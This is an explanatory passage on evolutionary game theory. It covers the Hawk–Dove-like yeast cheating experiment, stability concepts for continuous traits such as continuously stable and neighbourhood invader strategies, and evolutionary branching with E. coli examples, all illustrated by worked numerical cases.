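With only two strategies, a population can't circle, because its mix can only move up or down a line. This makes testing simpler, since researchers can start populations on either side of the predicted mix and watch whether they reach the same mix. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009) did this with baker's yeast in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*.

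Yeast grows on ordinary sugar by splitting it into simpler sugars with an enzyme that works just outside the cell. Gore and colleagues found that about 99% of the simpler sugar drifts away before the cell that produced it can take it in, so neighbouring cells get most of the benefit. They mixed normal yeast, which makes the enzyme, with a mutant strain that doesn't and so saves the resources needed to make it.

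The populations grew in well-mixed liquid, so cells met their own strain no more often than expected by chance. Gore and colleagues started the populations with different proportions of enzyme makers and cheaters. Each strain spread when it was rare, so over a wide range of conditions the populations moved towards a mix of both.

An enzyme maker can invade a population of cheaters because it keeps 1% of the sugar it produces. Among cheaters, simple sugar is almost absent, so even this small private supply increases growth a lot. Where enzyme makers are plentiful, everyone has enough sugar, and the extra 1% doesn't make up for the growth lost to making the enzyme. This works only because growth rises less than proportionally with the amount of sugar. If it rose in proportion, the 1% would add the same growth in both cases, and one strain would always win.

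The payoffs thus have the structure of Hawk–Dove, with the cheaters as Hawks. The result matches the theory's prediction for a game whose only ESS is a mix of both actions, and it came from reproduction rather than from people learning. Gore and colleagues could also shift the outcome by changing the payoffs. They did this by making the enzyme a greater burden to produce or by adding simple sugar to the liquid, which makes the enzyme less valuable.

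## Traits that vary by degree

Body size, effort and a plant's flowering date can take any value within a range, unlike Hawk and Dove, which are separate actions with only mixtures between them. A mutant may therefore differ only slightly from the residents. For such a trait, u(x, y) is the payoff of a rare individual with trait x in a population where everyone else has trait y.

Day and Taylor, in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* (2003), distinguish two requirements for a stable trait value. First, rare individuals who deviate from it must do worse than the rest. Second, if the whole population has shifted away from it, individuals who deviate back towards it must do better than the rest. In a game with finitely many actions and random pairing, a strategy that meets the ESS conditions meets both requirements, but when a trait varies by degree, a value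 can meet either one without the other.

### An equilibrium out of reach

A trait value s resists nearby mutants if u(x, s) < u(s, s) for every x close to s, other than s itself. The graph of mutants' payoffs against their traits then has a peak at s. This is the condition for a strict equilibrium, restricted to nearby mutants.

The fitness peak can shift as the population's trait value changes. A value s is convergence stable if, in any population close to s, mutants slightly closer to s do better than the residents and mutants slightly further away do worse. Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro introduced this idea in 1981. In 1983 Eshel named an equilibrium that is also convergence stable a continuously stable strategy. Cressman and Apaloo note that Alan Grafen independently recognized the need for this condition.

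They illustrate the difference with a family of games, which can be written as

u(x, y) = −ax² + bxy

with zero as the candidate. If a and b are positive, departing from zero has a cost, but there is a reward for departing in the same direction as everyone else. A mutant in a population at zero earns −ax² and the residents earn 0, so zero is a strict equilibrium if a is positive. In a population at y, the payoff changes with an individual's own trait at a rate of (b − 2a)y. Small steps therefore lead towards zero if b is less than 2a, and away from it if b is greater.

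If a is 1 and b is 3, zero is a strict equilibrium. But in a population at 0.1, the residents earn −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, and a mutant at 0.15 earns −0.0225 + 0.045 = 0.0225. The mutant spreads, and the population moves further from zero. The best reply to 0.1 is 0.15, and once everyone is at 0.15, the best reply is 0.225. If traits can range from −1 to 1, the population ends at 1 or −1, depending on which side of zero it started.

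*Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2017) gives a test based on best replies. If the population's trait rises by a small amount, the best reply must rise by less. Here it rises by one and a half times as much.

The same condition applies to populations whose members differ. *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species* (Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel, 2005) solved the replicator equation for normally distributed traits with payoffs of this kind. Suppose a is 1, b is 3, the traits start with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and payoffs are growth rates per generation. The mean then doubles in 150 generations while the standard deviation halves, so the population becomes more uniform as it moves away from the equilibrium.

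Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997), in *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence*, modelled long-term evolution as a random sequence of mutations and selection. They found that if mutations have small effects, a state is stable in the long run exactly when it is continuously stable. For a single trait, this result hardly depends on which small mutations are more common, but it may when several traits evolve together.

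### A few changing a lot, or everyone changing a little

In a game with finitely many actions, a population always returns to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance. Suppose all stag hunters start hunting hare 1% of the time. Hunting stag then yields 3.96 and hunting hare yields 3, so anyone who goes back to hunting only stag does better than the rest. Everyone changing a little has the same effect as a few individuals changing completely, because a mixture's payoff is the average of the payoffs of its parts.

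When a trait varies by degree, a large change in a few individuals is a different disturbance from a small change in everyone. Suppose a population is at zero, with a = 1 and b = 3 again. The average trait becomes 0.1 whether a tenth of the individuals change to 1 or everyone changes to 0.1, and an individual's payoff depends on the others only through this average. An individual at 1 then earns −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is less than the 0 earned at zero, so the first disturbance dies out. An individual at 0.1 earns −0.01 + 0.03 = 0.02, which is more than 0, so the second doesn't. The individual at 0.1 loses only a hundredth as much from its own trait as the individual at 1, whereas one that played 1 a tenth of the time would lose a tenth as much on average.

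Zero even has a uniform invasion barrier in this game. If a share e of the population has trait x, these mutants earn x²(3e − 1) and the residents earn 0. The residents therefore do better until the mutants make up a third of the population, whatever the size of x. In a game with finitely many strategies, a uniform barrier would also guarantee that the population returns to its original state after everyone has shifted slightly.

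Oechssler and Riedel (1998), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, measured the distance between populations only by how many individuals have changed. Two uniform populations are then as far apart as possible, even if their traits are almost equal, because everyone would have to mutate to turn one into the other. Oechssler and Riedel proved that a uniform invasion barrier keeps a uniform population close to its original state in this sense. This result covers the arrival of a few mutants at once. Convergence stability matters when the whole population changes, as when a run of warm springs could shift the flowering date of every plant, and when a population has never been at the equilibrium and must reach it from elsewhere.

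### Neighbourhood invader strategies

Convergence stability requires only that mutants slightly closer to s than the residents can invade. Joe Apaloo proposed a different test in 1997. A value s is a neighbourhood invader strategy if

u(s, y) > u(y, y) for every y close to s but different from it,

so that mutants with trait s itself can invade any nearby uniform population. This is the inequality that defines local superiority, applied to trait values instead of mixtures of actions. In the family above, it holds when b is less than a.

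*On the Stability of CSS under the Replicator Dynamic* (Louge, 2010) analyses two firms that set prices for similar products. Suppose a firm that charges x while its rival charges y sells 10 − 2x + 3y units and has no costs. The equilibrium price is 10. If everyone charges 11, each firm earns 231. A firm that switches to 10.75 earns about 231.1, but one that switches to 10 earns only 230. The price of 10 is continuously stable but is not a neighbourhood invader strategy. If prices are measured from the equilibrium and terms that a firm's own price doesn't affect are ignored, this game belongs to the same family, with a = 2 and b = 3.

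The outcome depends on which prices are in use. If some firms charge 10 and the rest charge 11, the price of 11 takes over once more than two thirds of them charge it. If all prices from 9 to 11 are in use, the best reply to any of them lies between 9.25 and 10.75. Against every rival, any price above 10.75 therefore earns less than 10.75 does, and any price below 9.25 earns less than 9.25 does. Once these prices die out, the best replies to the remaining ones lie in a narrower range, and as this repeats the population closes in on 10. Louge proves that this happens in every game with a single, continuously stable equilibrium if the best reply rises with the rival's choice, payoffs are continuous with a single peak, and the traits in use include the equilibrium and leave no gaps.

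Cressman and Apaloo report that, leaving aside borderline cases, a population with traits close to s, including s itself, always converges to s under the replicator equation if and only if s is both a strict equilibrium and a neighbourhood invader strategy. Neither condition is enough alone, as the four cases in the table show. Together, they also imply convergence stability.

| a | b | Zero resists nearby mutants (a > 0) | Small steps lead to zero (b < 2a) | Zero invades nearby populations (b < a) | Outcome |
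|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | settles at zero |
| 2 | 3 | yes | yes | no | settles at zero if the traits leave no gaps |
| 1 | 3 | yes | no | no | moves to one end of the range |
| −1 | −3 | no | yes | yes | splits into two types |

Cressman and Apaloo connect these ideas by asking what share of the population must already have trait s for it to earn more than the population's average. For a strict equilibrium, some share below 100% is enough. For a continuously stable strategy, half is enough, and if s is also a neighbourhood invader strategy, any share is enough. In the table, the trait zero needs more than two thirds of the population when a is 1 and b is 3, more than one third when a is 2 and b is 3, and no minimum share when a is 1 and b is 0.5.

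The borderline cases are a real exception. Oechssler and Riedel (2000), in *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models*, showed that none of the usual conditions, including Apaloo's, guarantees stability in every game with a continuous trait. Louge discusses an example from Eshel and Emilia Sansone, who published it in *Evolutionary and dynamic stability in continuous population games* (2003). The payoff is

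u(x, y) = (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴ − 2y⁴

A mutant in a population at zero earns −x⁴, so zero is a strict equilibrium. In a population at y, the residents earn −4y⁴ and someone at zero earns −y⁴, so zero is also a neighbourhood invader strategy. But individuals on opposite sides of zero do well against each other. In a population with half at 0.1 and half at −0.1, the average payoff is 0.0004, while someone at zero would earn −0.0001. Louge shows that zero also does worse than average when the traits are spread evenly around it. The tests don't detect this because they compare zero only with populations where everyone has the same trait, so nobody is on the opposite side. In the quadratic family, deviations to opposite sides cancel out, so the problem doesn't arise.

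The same two tests can apply to people's conventions. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* studies coordination games in which players have private preferences. A strategy in these games is a threshold for how strongly a player must prefer one option before choosing it. In the equilibria that withstand further talks, the thresholds are both strict equilibria and neighbourhood invader strategies, so they also survive if everyone's threshold shifts slightly.

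### Branching

In the last case in the table, a is −1 and b is −3, so the payoff is x² − 3xy. In a population at 0.1, the residents earn −0.02, a mutant at 0.05 earns −0.0125 and a mutant at 0.15 earns −0.0225, so small steps lead towards zero. At zero, the residents earn 0 and any mutant earns x², so mutants on either side can invade. Selection therefore brings the population to a point where the residents' trait earns the lowest payoff.

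Suppose half of the population is at 0.05 and the other half at −0.05, so the average trait is still zero. Each type earns 0.0025, an individual at zero earns 0, and a mutant at 0.1 earns 0.01. More extreme mutants do better, so the two types move apart until they reach the ends of the range. If the ends are −1 and 1, the population settles at half of each, and everyone earns 1. This mix is stable because the rarer type does better. If 60% were at 1, they would each earn 0.4, and the individuals at −1 would each earn 1.6.

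Evolutionary branching happens when a population evolves towards one trait value and then splits into groups with different values. Day and Taylor show that it can't happen in a game with finitely many actions if a mixture's payoff is the average of its parts' payoffs. In such games, any strategy that attracts nearby populations by small steps is an ESS, which rare mutants can't invade. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) describes branching as one possible outcome when individuals choose how much to invest in a shared good. The population first moves towards an intermediate investment and then splits into high and low investors.

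Competition for food can also cause branching. In a model that Cressman and Apaloo discuss, the trait could be beak size, which affects what seeds a bird can eat. The environment supports the most birds at trait 0, and birds with similar traits compete more strongly. In one version, the environment supports 100·exp(−x²/400) birds at trait x, and the strength of competition between traits x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/8).

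A mutant very close to the residents faces almost the same competition as they do, so it does better if it is on the side with more food. The population therefore moves towards 0. Once the residents are at 0, mutants at 1 or −1 have 0.25% less food but face about 12% less competition. With the model's growth rate of 0.1, the mutants increase by about 1.15% per unit of time, while the residents' numbers stay the same. In general, the population branches at 0 if competition weakens with distance faster than the food supply does. Cressman and Apaloo report that the new types branch again, until the traits follow a normal distribution.

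A similar split has occurred repeatedly in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement* describes ten populations growing in shaken tubes with 250 micrograms of glucose and 575 of acetate per millilitre. Each day, the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid, which allowed about 6.7 generations. The bacteria eat the glucose first and then switch to acetate, a poorer food. How soon they switch can vary by degree.

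Two types evolved in each of the ten populations, according to *Can You Sequence Ecology?*, a commentary on later work with these bacteria. Slow switchers grow faster on glucose but take longer to change to acetate than fast switchers, which can start on acetate at once. Each type can invade a population of the other when rare, as in a branched population. *Calibration and analysis of genome-based models for microbial ecology* reports that slow switchers invaded first, then fast switchers, and that the ancestral type all but disappeared.

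Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, followed the genetic changes over 1,200 generations, about 180 days at that pace. They found that the split had a similar genetic basis and followed a similar course in populations that had evolved independently, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The benefit of some of the fast switchers' mutations depended on whether slow switchers had already evolved, so the slow switchers helped create the conditions that favored the fast ones.

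These results support the part of the theory in which each type has an advantage when rare. They are weaker evidence for the earlier part, in which a uniform population evolves by small steps to a point where selection begins to disfavor intermediate traits. The slow switchers could already invade the ancestor, and single mutations in bacteria can have large effects.

Splits like this are common but not inevitable. *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* reports that different types evolved and coexisted for hundreds of generations in 11 of 15 experiments with *E. coli* in a constant environment. Splits can also begin quickly. In *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, researchers took one of two coexisting types from another long-running experiment and grew it alone, and after about 60 generations, 2 of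 12 cultures contained a mixture of large and small colonies.
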